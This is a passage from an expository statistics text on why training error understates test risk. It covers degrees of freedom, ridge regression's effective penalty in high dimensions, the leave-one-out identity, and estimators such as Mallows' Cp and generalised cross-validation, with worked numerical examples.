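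The theorem is about the average gap over many draws of the labels, and the gap in one sample can be quite different. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* fits a fourth-degree polynomial, with five parameters, by least squares to 20 simulated points with noise variance 2. The expected gap is 2 × 2 × 5/20 = 1. In the sample shown, the training error was 1.99 and the true error at the same inputs was 2.40, a gap of 0.41.

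Counting parameters can badly understate the covariance if the analyst has used the labels to choose the features. Suppose there are 100 orthogonal features, none of which has any effect, and the noise is Gaussian. The analyst keeps a feature if it lowers the sum of squared residuals by more than 2σ², which amounts to minimising Mallows' Cp. About 16 features survive on average. Sixteen features picked in advance would give 16 degrees of freedom, but these survived because they happened to fit the noise, and the covariance formula gives about 57. In *Excess Optimism*, Tibshirani and Rosset study this excess over the parameter count. They cite a rough calculation by Breiman from 1992 that implies an excess of about 42 degrees of freedom in this case, which agrees with the difference between 57 and 16. They also show that if the candidate models are nested, so that each adds features to the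 one before, the excess is at most 10 degrees of freedom when there is no signal, however many models the analyst compares.

The lasso also selects features, by penalising the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. Yet for a fixed penalty and Gaussian noise, its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of nonzero parameters. Rosset and Tibshirani attribute this result to Zou and colleagues and to later work by Tibshirani and Taylor. In the example, a lasso with a suitable penalty would keep the same 16 features and have 16 degrees of freedom instead of 57, because shrinking the parameters it keeps exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search. The Cp rule, by contrast, makes a parameter jump from zero to its full least-squares value as the labels change, and Stein's formula does not apply to such jumps.

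A version of the theorem also holds for other losses. For logistic regression, the covariance is between the label and the fitted log-odds. Large-sample theory predicts that the sum of these covariances is close to the number of parameters. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* reports an average estimate of 23.1 in a simulation with 17 parameters, based on 200 transplant patients.

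### An example with 200 training examples

Suppose we fit the model by least squares with n = 200, p = 50, σ² = 1 and Gaussian inputs. The model leaves out part of the true function. This part, η, has mean zero and variance A = 0.5 and is independent of the features in the model, as in the case of omitted features in the previous section. The best-in-class parameter β* therefore has a test risk of A + σ² = 1.5.

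The fit absorbs 50 of the 200 directions in the list of labels, so on average it absorbs a quarter of the noise and a quarter of η. This reduces the approximation error at the training inputs from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The table lists all the contributions.

| Contribution | Training error | Error on fresh labels, same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unmodelled signal that remains | 0.375 | 0.375 |
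| Variance of the fitted values | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Covariance of noise and fit | −0.500 | 0 |
| Total | 1.125 | 1.625 |

The least-squares identity gives the same training error by another route. The estimation error at the training inputs is a quarter of 1.5, which is 0.375, and 1.5 − 0.375 = 1.125. (It is a coincidence that 0.375 appears twice.)

The training error is 25% below A + σ². An analyst who believed that it lacked only the variance might add σ²p/n once, but this gives 1.375, which is still below 1.5 and well below 1.625. The analyst has to add the variance twice, once to cancel the net subtraction and once to account for the fit's error on fresh labels.

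The absorbed part of the unmodelled signal, η, also affects the two errors differently. η keeps the same values when we draw fresh labels at the same 200 inputs, so absorbing a quarter of it lowers the error on those labels by 0.125. It does not help predictions at other inputs, because η is unrelated to the features.

The error on fresh labels therefore depends on what counts as the input. If η comes from an unrecorded measurement, such as a patient's diet, that changes between the two sets of labels, it behaves like label noise. The noise variance is then effectively 1.5, and the optimism is 2 × 1.5 × 50/200 = 0.75. The training error is still 1.125, but the error on fresh labels is 1.875. We cannot determine which error applies from the training data, because they are the same in both cases.

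### When training error equals approximation error plus noise

For β* itself, the statement is exact on average. Any other predictor chosen without using the sample has an expected training error equal to its own test risk, which is higher than A + σ². For example, if a predictor was fitted to a different sample, its error on this one includes the full estimation variance, which is why people hold out test data.

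The training error of a predictor fitted to the sample is close to σ² + A if the degrees of freedom are small compared with n and the shrinkage bias is negligible. For least squares with an unmodelled part independent of the features, the expected training error is exactly (σ² + A)(1 − p/n), so it is within 1% of σ² + A only if there are at least 100 examples per parameter.

The gap between training and test error can close quickly as the number of examples grows. Bach fitted a fifth-degree polynomial, which has six parameters, to noisy data from a quadratic function. With 10 examples, the training error was 0.02 and the test error 0.23. With 100 examples they were 0.06 and 0.07, and with 1,000 both were 0.06. These are single runs, but as expected, the training error rises towards the noise level as the test error falls.

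When the training error of least squares is close to A + σ², the test risk is usually close to it too. With Gaussian inputs and an independent unmodelled part, the training error cannot stay near A + σ² while the variance V is a large part of the test risk, because whenever V is large enough to matter, fitting also lowers the training error noticeably below A + σ². The shorthand "training error omits the variance" is therefore accurate mainly when the variance is negligible.

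With a ridge penalty, the training error can equal A + σ² by coincidence. This example again uses n = 200 and p = 50, with a well-specified model, σ² = 1, ‖β*‖² = 1, and inputs fixed so that Σ̂ is the identity matrix. The formulas for linear fits give the following averages.

| Penalty λ | Training error | Error on fresh labels, same inputs | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
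| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 0.10 |

At λ = 0.81 the training error equals σ², but only because the shrinkage bias adds as much error as fitting the noise removes. The error on fresh labels is higher there than with no penalty. It is lowest at λ = 0.25, where the extra term in the ridge identity averages to zero. The training error is then as far below σ² as the error on fresh labels is above it. This symmetry at the best penalty holds whenever Σ̂ is proportional to the identity matrix, but not in general.

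The table also shows that a fit can have low optimism and still predict poorly. A penalty of 4 nearly closes the gap between the two errors by making both of them large.

### Fixed-X, same-X and random-X errors

All of the exact results on optimism above compare the training error with the error on fresh labels at the same inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani distinguish three errors here. The fixed-X error treats the training inputs as given numbers and averages over the labels only:

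E[(1/n) Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)² | X].

The same-X error averages this over random draws of the training inputs, and the random-X error is the test risk. In his lecture slides on linear regression, Abu-Mostafa plots the curves σ²(1 − p/n) and σ²(1 + p/n) and calls the upper one the expected out-of-sample error. But his calculation uses fresh labels at the training inputs, so the upper curve is a fixed-X error in Rosset and Tibshirani's terms.

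Moving from fixed-X to same-X changes the optimism little. For least squares, the optimism is 2σ²p/n for every X with linearly independent columns, so averaging over X does not change it. For ridge regression, tr S depends on X, so the same-X optimism is 2σ²E[tr S]/n.

The random-X optimism is the same-X optimism plus the excess bias and excess variance described in the previous section. The two excess terms can make up most of the total. In the example with y = x², there is no label noise, so every covariance is zero and fresh labels at the same inputs would match the old ones. The training error and the same-X error are both 0.2, but the test risk is 0.825. In the example with 200 training points, moving to new inputs raises the error from 1.625 to about 2.00.

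Whether the fixed-X error is good enough depends on how the predictor will be used. Bach considers it justified when the inputs form a fixed grid, as they might in a designed experiment. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* gives three reasons why classical work on regression preferred it: the mathematics is easier, there is no need to specify a distribution for the inputs, and the result is more relevant to the data in hand. For example, widely spread inputs make β̂ more accurate, and an analyst with such inputs may want an error estimate that reflects this. But most predictors have to work on cases outside the training set, where the fixed-X error leaves out a source of error.

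The weights behind the fitted values explain why a heavy ridge penalty can make the error lower at new inputs. With a large λ, the fitted value at xᵢ is approximately

ŷᵢ ≈ (1/(nλ)) Σⱼ (xᵢᵀxⱼ) yⱼ.

With p independent standard Gaussian features, the label yᵢ has a weight proportional to ‖xᵢ‖², or about p, in the fitted value at xᵢ, while the other labels have weights of order √p. This large weight makes the fitted value noisier than a prediction at a new input, which has no label of its own in the sample. As λ grows, the variance at new inputs divided by that at training inputs tends to n/(n + p + 1). Rosset and Tibshirani simulated this with n = 300, p = 100 and no signal, where the limit is 0.75. The variance was smaller at new inputs once λ exceeded about 0.8.

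This can happen even when the penalty is chosen separately to minimize each error. Liang and Tan (2024), in *On Ridge Estimation in High-dimensional Rotationally Sparse Linear Regression*, study problems in which a few directions of large variance contain nearly all of the signal and many directions of small variance contain almost none. They prove that, if the two groups of variances are far enough apart, the lowest achievable excess error can be much smaller at new inputs than at the training inputs.

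## Training error and test risk of ridge regression in high dimensions

The least-squares fit with n = 200 and p = 50 has a training error of 1.125. For Gaussian features, its test risk is

(σ² + A)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1) = 1.5 × 199/149 ≈ 2.00.

Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, credit this exact formula to a 1983 paper by Breiman and Freedman, among others.

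New inputs have new values of η, the unmodelled part of the signal, so the test risk should be compared with 1.875, the error at the training inputs when both η and the label noise are redrawn. The remaining 0.128 arises because the variance of the inputs in the sample covariance Σ̂ differs from their true variance in some directions. If Σ = I, the features have variance 1 in every direction, but with four examples per parameter the eigenvalues of Σ̂ range from about 0.25 to about 2.25. Along an eigenvector of Σ̂ with eigenvalue s, the error in the fitted parameters has variance 1.5/(200s). The training inputs have variance s in that direction, so this adds 1.5/200 = 0.0075 to the error at the training inputs, whatever s is. New inputs have variance 1, so it adds 0.0075/s to the error at new inputs, which is 0.03 for the smallest eigenvalue and 0.0033 for the largest. The average of 1/s is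 about 1.34, so over 50 directions the estimation error is 0.375 at the training inputs and 0.503 at new ones, a difference of 0.128.

According to the formula, an extra feature that is independent of the others lowers the test risk only if it accounts for more than 1/(n − p − 1) of σ² + A, which here is 0.010 of the variance of the label. A feature with no effect raises the test risk from 2.003 to 2.017 but lowers the expected training error from 1.125 to 1.118.

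The ratio of test risk to training error is 1.78, close to 1/(1 − p/n)² = (4/3)². We can see where the square comes from by comparing each training residual with the error of a fit made without that example.

### The leave-one-out identity

Suppose a ridge fit has fitted values ŷ = Sy. We remove example i and refit on the other n − 1 examples, keeping the total penalty on the sum of squared errors at nλ‖β‖². The new fit predicts ŷ₋ᵢ at xᵢ, with error e₋ᵢ = yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ.

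Now put example i back, but with the label ŷ₋ᵢ instead of yᵢ. The fit without example i already minimises the penalised error on the other examples, and it has no error on the altered one, so it also minimises the total for all n. Its fitted value at xᵢ is ŷ₋ᵢ. Finally, restore the true label. This raises the label by e₋ᵢ, and since the fitted values are linear in the labels, it raises the fitted value at xᵢ by Sᵢᵢe₋ᵢ. Hence ŷᵢ = ŷ₋ᵢ + Sᵢᵢe₋ᵢ, and subtracting both sides from yᵢ gives

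yᵢ − ŷᵢ = (1 − Sᵢᵢ)e₋ᵢ.

The identity is exact for any data and any λ > 0. It also holds for least squares as long as the other n − 1 examples determine a unique fit. Suppose the only training example has features (1, 1) and label 2, and λ = 1. Leaving it out leaves no data, so the ridge estimate is zero and the leave-one-out error is 2. Sᵢᵢ is 2/3, so the training residual is 2/3, and its square is the training error of 4/9 found earlier.

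The leave-one-out error e₋ᵢ is a true prediction error because the model is fit without example i. Its expected square is the test risk of a fit to n − 1 examples. This risk includes label noise, approximation error, shrinkage bias and estimation variance. Each training residual is the corresponding leave-one-out error multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1.

The factor 1 − Sᵢᵢ, which shrinks the leave-one-out error to the training residual, can differ widely between examples. If we fit y = βx to nine examples with x = 1 and one with x = 10, the last example has an expected squared leave-one-out error of σ²(1 + 100/9), or 12.1σ². But its 1 − Sᵢᵢ is only 9/109, and multiplying by the square of this factor gives the expected squared residual of 0.08σ² from the previous section. For the other nine examples, 1 − Sᵢᵢ is 0.99.

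### A common factor in high dimensions

With many features of comparable importance, the factors 1 − Sᵢᵢ are nearly equal. One can write them as

1 − Sᵢᵢ = 1/(1 + qᵢ), with qᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX − xᵢxᵢᵀ + nλI)⁻¹xᵢ.

The matrix in qᵢ depends only on the other examples, so it is independent of xᵢ. Given those examples, the matrix is fixed and qᵢ is a weighted sum of squares in p directions. Unless a few directions dominate the sum, the random deviations largely cancel and qᵢ is close to its mean, which is the same for every example.

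For least squares with Gaussian features, we can calculate the spread of the factors exactly. With n = 200 and p = 50, they have mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.043. With n = 2,000 and p = 500, the mean is the same and the standard deviation falls to 0.014.

The average of the factors is c = 1 − tr S/n. If every factor is close to c, the training error is close to c² times the mean squared leave-one-out error. That leave-one-out error is close to the test risk. In the example with 200 training points, this approximation gives a training error of 0.75² × 2.003 = 1.127, and the exact value is 1.125.

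### The effective ridge

The same substitution explains how a finite sample changes the effect of a ridge penalty. The ridge estimate satisfies

(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) = λβ̂.

The left side is the pull of the data on the parameters, and the right side is the pull of the penalty towards zero. Replace each training residual by c·e₋ᵢ and divide by c:

(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢe₋ᵢ = κβ̂, with κ = λ/c.

The penalty is therefore κ, which is larger than λ, when expressed in terms of errors on examples not used in the fit. Fitting reduces the training residuals, which counteract the penalty, so a given λ shrinks the parameters more than it would with unlimited data.

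To find κ, suppose that the model is well specified and average the last equation over training samples. Because xᵢ is independent of the fit to the other examples, the average of xᵢe₋ᵢ is Σ(β* − β̄), apart from the slight difference between fitting n − 1 examples and fitting n. So Σ(β* − β̄) = κβ̄, or

β̄ = Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹β*.

This is the solution of ridge regression on the whole population with penalty κ. For given inputs, on the other hand, the average of the ridge estimate over label noise is Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β*. Averaging this over inputs must give the same β̄ whatever β* is, so the average of Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ is Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹. The trace of the first matrix is tr S. The trace of the second is

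df1(κ) = Tr Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹ = Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ),

where the sⱼ are now the eigenvalues of Σ. This is the first of the two counts of degrees of freedom. A direction with variance far above κ adds nearly 1 to it, and one with variance far below κ adds nearly 0. Therefore c = 1 − df1(κ)/n, and since c = λ/κ,

κ(1 − df1(κ)/n) = λ.

For each λ > 0 this equation has exactly one positive solution, the effective ridge κ. The argument above is a sketch, because it treats c as a constant and neglects the difference between n and n − 1. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, reviews the random matrix theory that makes the argument rigorous and calls the increase from λ to κ "self-induced" regularisation.

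Rearranging the equation gives the size of the increase:

κ − λ = (1/n) Σⱼ κsⱼ/(sⱼ + κ).

Each direction adds at most its own variance divided by n, so κ lies between λ and λ + Tr Σ/n. Directions with variance far below κ add nearly this maximum. For instance, 10,000 features of variance 0.01 add about 0.5 to the penalty when n = 200, provided κ is much larger than 0.01. Many weak features together therefore act as a ridge penalty on the strong ones. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) use this fact in the proofs of *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*. They also show that the part of the signal carried by such weak features acts as extra label noise, since the fit cannot learn it.

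The increase can have a large effect on the weaker directions. Suppose there are many independent pairs of correlated features with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, as in the earlier example, and as many features as training examples. A penalty of 0.1 then gives κ ≈ 0.243, so the average fit keeps 89% of each component with variance 1.9 but only 29% of each component with variance 0.1. With unlimited data, it would keep 95% and 50%.

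As λ tends to zero with p < n, κ also tends to zero, and λ/κ tends to 1 − p/n, the factor for least squares. When p > n, κ instead tends to a positive number, and the limiting model fits the training data exactly.

An analyst can estimate κ without knowing Σ, because κ ≈ λ/(1 − tr S/n) and tr S depends only on the training inputs and the penalty. The analyst can therefore use the ratio of the two errors to estimate test risk.

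### Deterministic equivalents

The step that replaced Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ by Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹ uses a deterministic equivalent, a fixed matrix that can stand in for a random one in certain calculations. In *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, Stark and Dörnemann (2026) call a matrix M' a deterministic equivalent of a random matrix M if Tr[Θ(M − M')] tends to zero as n grows, for every Θ in a suitable class of fixed matrices.

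The two matrices can have quite different eigenvalues. If Σ = I, p = 2n and λ = 2/3, then κ = 2 and the equivalent matrix is one third of the identity. Half of the random matrix's eigenvalues are 0, because the n training inputs span only half the space. The others equal s/(s + 2/3), where s is a nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂. Since s ranges from about 0.17 to 5.83, they lie between about 0.20 and 0.90. But for any unit vector v chosen independently of the sample, vᵀΣ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹v is close to 1/3, because v is spread across all the eigenvectors of Σ̂. The replacement fails if v depends on the sample, for example if it is an eigenvector of Σ̂.

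Products need more care. The test risk is quadratic in the fit, so it involves the inverse of Σ̂ + λI twice. If we simply replaced both copies by their equivalents, we would be squaring an average instead of averaging a square, and this would leave out the variance. Bach gives the correct rule for the product that determines the error in the signal:

λ²(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≃ κ²(Σ + κI)⁻¹Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹ / (1 − df2(κ)/n),

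where ≃ denotes a deterministic equivalent and

df2(κ) = Tr Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻² = Σⱼ (sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ))²

is the second count of degrees of freedom. Each term is the square of the corresponding term of df1 and hence smaller, so df2 never exceeds df1.

### The formulas for test risk and training error

The factor 1/(1 − df2/n) has an intuitive explanation. Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, describes a simpler problem with the same risk as ridge regression. For each eigenvector of Σ, with eigenvalue s, one observes √s times the component of β* along it, plus independent Gaussian noise of variance ω²/n. One then estimates each component separately by ridge regression with penalty κ. The excess risk in this problem is

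κ²β*ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²β* + ω² df2(κ)/n.

The first term is the squared shrinkage bias B, and the second is the estimation variance V. For the two problems to match, the noise level ω² must equal the test risk R, which is σ² plus the excess risk.

At first sight the noise level should be σ², since σ² is the variance of the label noise. But the equation for κβ̂ contains the leave-one-out errors e₋ᵢ, whose mean square is R. When an example enters the fit, the errors that the other examples have caused distort its contribution in the same way as label noise would. The test risk therefore appears on both sides:

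R = σ² + B + (df2/n)R.

Solving for R gives

R = [κ²β*ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²β* + σ²] / (1 − df2/n).

The variance is V = (df2/n)R, so df2/n is the fraction of the total test risk R that comes from variance. As df2 approaches n, errors in the fit keep producing further errors, and the test risk diverges.

The leave-one-out identity then gives the training error:

training error = (1 − df1/n)²R = (λ/κ)²R.

Atanasov and colleagues derive both formulas in the proportional limit, and Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove versions with error bounds for finite samples. If the model leaves out a part η of the signal that has mean zero and is independent of the features, σ² + A replaces σ² in both formulas.

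In this regime the training error is (λ/κ)²(σ² + A + B + V), which is the test risk R multiplied by (λ/κ)². It includes the variance V, reduced by the same factor as the label noise σ², so the phrase "training error omits the variance" is not literally true here. If df1 is much smaller than n, the factor is close to 1 and V is a small share of R, so the phrase is a harmless shorthand, as it was for least squares.

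For fixed inputs, the bias and variance of a ridge fit have similar formulas, with Σ̂ in place of Σ, λ in place of κ, and no denominator. Bach therefore describes two effects of moving to random inputs: the penalty grows from λ to κ, and the excess risk explodes if the degrees of freedom come too close to n. Bach notes that df1 and df2 are usually much smaller than n at the best penalty, which makes both effects small. The next example is an exception.

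### An example with twice as many parameters as examples

Suppose that Σ = I, p/n = 2, ‖β*‖² = 1, σ² = 1 and λ = 2/3, in a well-specified model. All the eigenvalues of Σ are 1, so df1/n = 2/(1 + κ), and the equation for κ becomes quadratic:

κ² − (λ + p/n − 1)κ − λ = 0.

With these numbers it is κ² − (5/3)κ − 2/3 = 0, and its positive solution is κ = 2. (The explicit solution printed in Atanasov and colleagues has 4λp/n under the square root where 4λ should be. This is apparently a misprint, and it would give κ ≈ 2.26. One line of their derivation of the training error also has the wrong sign on the noise term, but the final formula is right.)

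The average fit is β*/(1 + κ), one third of β*. The squared bias is the square of the missing two thirds, B = 4/9. Next, df2/n = 2/(1 + κ)² = 2/9, so the test risk is

R = (4/9 + 1)/(1 − 2/9) = 13/7 ≈ 1.857.

The variance is 2/9 of the test risk, or 26/63 ≈ 0.413. The shrinkage factor for the residuals is λ/κ = 1/3, so the training error is (1/3)² = 1/9 of the test risk, or 13/63 ≈ 0.206. If the training error lacked only the variance, it would be σ² + B ≈ 1.444, seven times its actual value.

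The table repeats the calculation for other penalties.

| λ | κ | λ/κ | Squared bias B | Variance V | Test risk | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.360 | 0.640 | 2.000 | 0.080 |
| 0.667 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.444 | 0.413 | 1.857 | 0.206 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 0.56 | 0.610 | 0.171 | 1.781 | 0.562 |
| 7.2 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.810 | 0.037 | 1.847 | 1.182 |

The test risk is lowest at λ = 2 and varies by about 12% over the table, while the training error increases almost fifteenfold. Nearly all of this increase comes from the factor (λ/κ)². A model that always predicts zero has a test risk of 2, the same as the ridge fit with λ = 0.3, but its training error is also 2, which is 25 times that of the ridge fit.

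Even at the best penalty, the fit uses almost half as many effective directions as there are examples (df1/n = 0.44), so the effects of random inputs remain large. The effective ridge is 3.56 instead of 2, and the training error is less than a third of the test risk.

### Shrinking and subtracting

In the previous section, we described the training error as a sum from which fitting subtracts a term, while the formulas above give it as the test risk times a factor below 1. Both descriptions are correct, and we can check that they agree in the example with λ = 2/3. The first two columns of the next table come from averaging the formulas for fixed inputs over the random inputs. The last column also defines bias and variance for given inputs.

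| Contribution | Training error | Fresh labels, same inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squared bias for given inputs | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.571 |
| Variance due to label noise | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.286 |
| Covariance of noise and fit | −1.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.206 | 1.540 | 1.857 |

This convention gives a squared bias of 4/7 and a variance of 2/7 at new inputs. The earlier values of 4/9 and 26/63 came from averaging over the inputs as well, which moves 8/63 from bias to variance without changing the total.

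The rows that depend on label noise add up to 0.143 in the first column and 1.286 in the last, so the covariance term reduces the noise part of the training error to exactly one ninth of its value at new inputs. The bias is also one ninth as large at the training inputs, 0.063 compared with 0.571. No covariance term acts on the bias, but it is smaller there because the fit can match the signal better at the training inputs than elsewhere.

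The ridge identity gives the same total. The training error of β* is 1, and subtracting 34/63 for the estimation error at the training inputs and 16/63 for the penalty term leaves 13/63. The penalty term raised the training error in the earlier example with a single training point, but it lowers it here because noise has made β̂ long enough for β̂ᵀ(β̂ − β*) to be positive on average.

For least squares with p < n, the test risk in the proportional limit is (σ² + A)/(1 − p/n). Multiplying it by (1 − p/n)² gives (σ² + A)(1 − p/n), the same training error as subtraction gave. When p/n is small, the test risk is about (σ² + A)(1 + p/n) and the factor is about 1 − 2p/n. Multiplying by the factor therefore removes about 2(σ² + A)p/n, which is twice the variance and the same amount that the covariance term removes.

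The multiplicative description makes it easier to convert between training error and test risk, because it requires only the factor λ/κ, not σ² or β*. Subtraction explains the cause better, because it separates the noise that the fit absorbs from the error this noise causes at other inputs. Subtraction also holds exactly for every sample, whereas the common factor is an approximation that depends on the distribution of the inputs.

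### Assumptions and accuracy

Bach's version of the theory assumes that each input has the form x = Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are independent, with mean zero, variance 1 and light tails. The entries need not be Gaussian. For example, they can be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The theory also assumes that n and p grow in proportion, that the eigenvalues of Σ have a limiting distribution and stay within fixed positive bounds, and that β* has bounded length. Some of these conditions are stronger than necessary. Eigenvalues that decay as a power law violate the eigenvalue condition, but Bach reports that the formulas still matched simulations.

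The argument does need the quantities qᵢ to be nearly equal. Suppose we multiply each input by its own random scale, 1 for half of the examples and 3 for the other half. The features remain uncorrelated, but qᵢ is about nine times as large for the examples scaled by 3, so the two halves have different shrinkage factors. A single κ defined from Σ no longer describes the fit, however large n and p are. This is one reason formulas for Gaussian inputs can fail for heavy-tailed ones.

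The examples also have to be independent. If a data set contains several measurements of the same patient, the fit that leaves one out still uses others that are nearly the same. The leave-one-out identity still holds, but the mean square of e₋ᵢ can be well below the error on a new patient. The training error would then understate the test risk by more than the factor (λ/κ)² implies.

If the model is misspecified, the unmodelled part η must also behave like independent noise. Nonlinear functions of the included features do so only under further conditions, which are studied in the theory of random features.

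Several recent results bound the error of the formulas at finite n, up to constants, whereas limits alone do not determine how large n must be. Cheng and Montanari showed in 2022 that the relative error is of order n^(−1/2) for the bias and 1/n for the variance, both defined for given inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their theorem also covers infinitely many features if the total variance is finite, but it requires the signal to lie mainly in directions of large variance. Misiakiewicz and Saeed removed this condition. For features whose quadratic forms concentrate as well as those of Gaussian vectors, they bound the relative error of both the test-risk and the training-error formula by a multiple of n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds with high probability for a single training set, not just on average over training sets.

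These bounds are relative, so they remain useful when the test risk is very small, as it can be with little label noise. They get worse as the penalty decreases, unless enough weak features act as an additional penalty. Misiakiewicz and Saeed bound this deterioration by the sixth power of the inverse penalty, but do not expect that power to be the best possible.

Stark and Dörnemann make much weaker assumptions about the data, requiring only that the entries of z are independent with bounded fourth moments and that Σ has bounded eigenvalues. The eigenvalues can therefore be arbitrarily small and need not approach any limiting distribution. The error of their deterministic equivalent depends on the matrix Θ, and is of order 1/n for an average over all directions, such as df1/p, but of order n^(−1/2) for a single direction. We can therefore predict the shrinkage factor λ/κ more precisely than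 the squared bias, which depends on the direction of β*.

The constants in these bounds are unknown or very large, so the evidence for moderate n comes from exact formulas and simulations. For least squares with n = 200 and p = 50, the limiting formula gives a test risk of 2.000, and the exact expectation is 2.003. Atanasov and colleagues simulated ridge regression with Σ = I and a penalty of only 0.001, using 20 training sets at each ratio of p to n. The measured training error, test error, bias and variance agreed closely with the theory.

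## Estimating test risk from training error

Two classical formulas estimate prediction error from the training data alone. Mallows' Cp adds to the training error the amount by which the covariance between noise and fit lowers it. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) divides the training error by the square of the factor by which fitting shrinks the residuals. The two estimates can differ considerably on the same data because Cp estimates the error at the training inputs, while GCV estimates the error at new ones.

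### Mallows' Cp

For least squares, Cp is

training error + 2σ²p/n.

Mallows' original statistic is this quantity multiplied by n/σ², minus n. In the example with n = 200, p = 50, σ² = 1 and A = 0.5, the expected training error is 1.125, so Cp averages 1.625, which equals the expected error on fresh labels at the same 200 inputs.

Computing Cp requires σ², however. The usual estimate divides the training error by 1 − p/n. Here it gives 1.5, which includes unmodelled signal as well as noise. Cp then becomes 1.875, which is the error at the training inputs if the unmodelled signal were redrawn along with the noise. If p ≥ n, least squares generally leaves no residuals, so σ² has to be obtained another way. For ridge regression, tr S replaces p.

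### Generalised cross-validation

The GCV estimate is

training error / (1 − tr S/n)².

In the example, GCV estimates the test risk as 1.125/0.75² = 2.000, and the exact value is 2.003. When the features are Gaussian and the unmodelled signal is independent of them, multiplying the training error by n(n − 1)/((n − p)(n − p − 1)) gives an exactly unbiased estimate. This multiplier is 1.781 here, compared with 1.778 for GCV.

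Craven and Wahba introduced GCV in 1978. Exact leave-one-out cross-validation divides each residual by its own factor 1 − Sᵢᵢ, while GCV divides them all by the average factor. According to *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022), the original motivation was to make cross-validation invariant to rotation. Multiplying X and the label vector on the left by the same orthogonal matrix leaves the ridge coefficients unchanged, but it mixes the examples, so the leave-one-out errors change. GCV stays the same because it depends only on the length of the residual vector and the trace of S.

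Averaging the factors is harmful when they differ widely. In the earlier example with nine inputs at 1 and one at 10, GCV averages 1.11σ², while the mean squared leave-one-out error averages 2.12σ², most of it from the input at 10.

The next table compares the two estimates in the least-squares example and in the ridge example with p = 2n and λ = 2/3, taking σ² = 1 as known.

| Fit | Training error | Cp | Error at old inputs | GCV | Test risk |
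|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, p = n/4 | 1.125 | 1.625 | 1.625 | 2.000 | 2.003 |
| Ridge, p = 2n | 0.206 | 1.540 | 1.540 | 1.857 | 1.857 |

Cp and GCV are each accurate for the error they target. If we redraw only the labels, training and test error differ only by the covariance term, which Cp corrects for. GCV approximates the leave-one-out errors, each measured at an input not used in the fit.

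The distinction hardly matters when p/n is small. If the analyst estimates σ² from the residuals, GCV for least squares is 1/(1 − (p/n)²) times Cp. GCV is therefore 0.01% larger than Cp at p/n = 0.01, 7% larger at 0.25, and more than five times as large at 0.9. Wei and colleagues note that statisticians first studied GCV as an estimate of the error over a fixed sample, which is what Cp estimates.

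Cross-validation with a few large folds also estimates the error at new inputs, but for a model fitted to fewer examples. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, warn that the resulting bias can be significant when n and p are comparable. In the example, five-fold cross-validation fits each model to 160 examples, which gives a test risk of 2.19.

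### Kernels and pretrained networks

Ridge predictions depend on the features only through inner products between examples. A kernel is a function that computes these inner products directly, so the number of features can be very large or infinite. For the training set they form the n × n matrix G = XXᵀ. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, proposed to estimate the test risk by

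(1/n) yᵀ(G/n + λI)⁻²y / [(1/n) Tr (G/n + λI)⁻¹]².

This formula is GCV in another form. The ridge residuals are λ(G/n + λI)⁻¹y, so the numerator is the training error divided by λ². The expression in square brackets is (1 − tr S/n)/λ, and the powers of λ cancel. The bracket also estimates 1/κ, where κ is the effective ridge, so the formula multiplies the training error by (κ/λ)².

Jacot and colleagues assume in their proof that the observations can be treated as Gaussian when computing the mean and variance of the fit. To test their estimate on non-Gaussian data, they trained on 2,000 MNIST images of handwritten sevens and nines and on 1,000 simulated particle-physics events from the Higgs data set. The estimate was close to the measured risk for three kinds of kernel and a range of penalties. With only 200 images, choosing settings by the estimate worked as well as choosing them by four-fold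 cross-validation. They also suggest using the estimate to select the kernel. Searching over many kernels could bring back some of the optimism that the formula removes, as searching over features does.

In 2022 Wei and colleagues ran a much larger test using residual networks, a standard type of image classifier, with 18 to 101 layers. Most had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The features for each image were the derivatives of the network's output with respect to all its parameters. They fitted kernel ridge regression to several image data sets, varying n and λ, and compared GCV's predictions with the measured risk. Over 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured value in both absolute and relative terms. Predictions were least accurate when the penalty was small.

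They tried two other predictors of the risk, one based on the eigenvalues of the sample covariance and one on the length of β̂. The table gives each one's correlation with the measured risk.

| Data set and network | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Length of β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 18 layers, not pretrained | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
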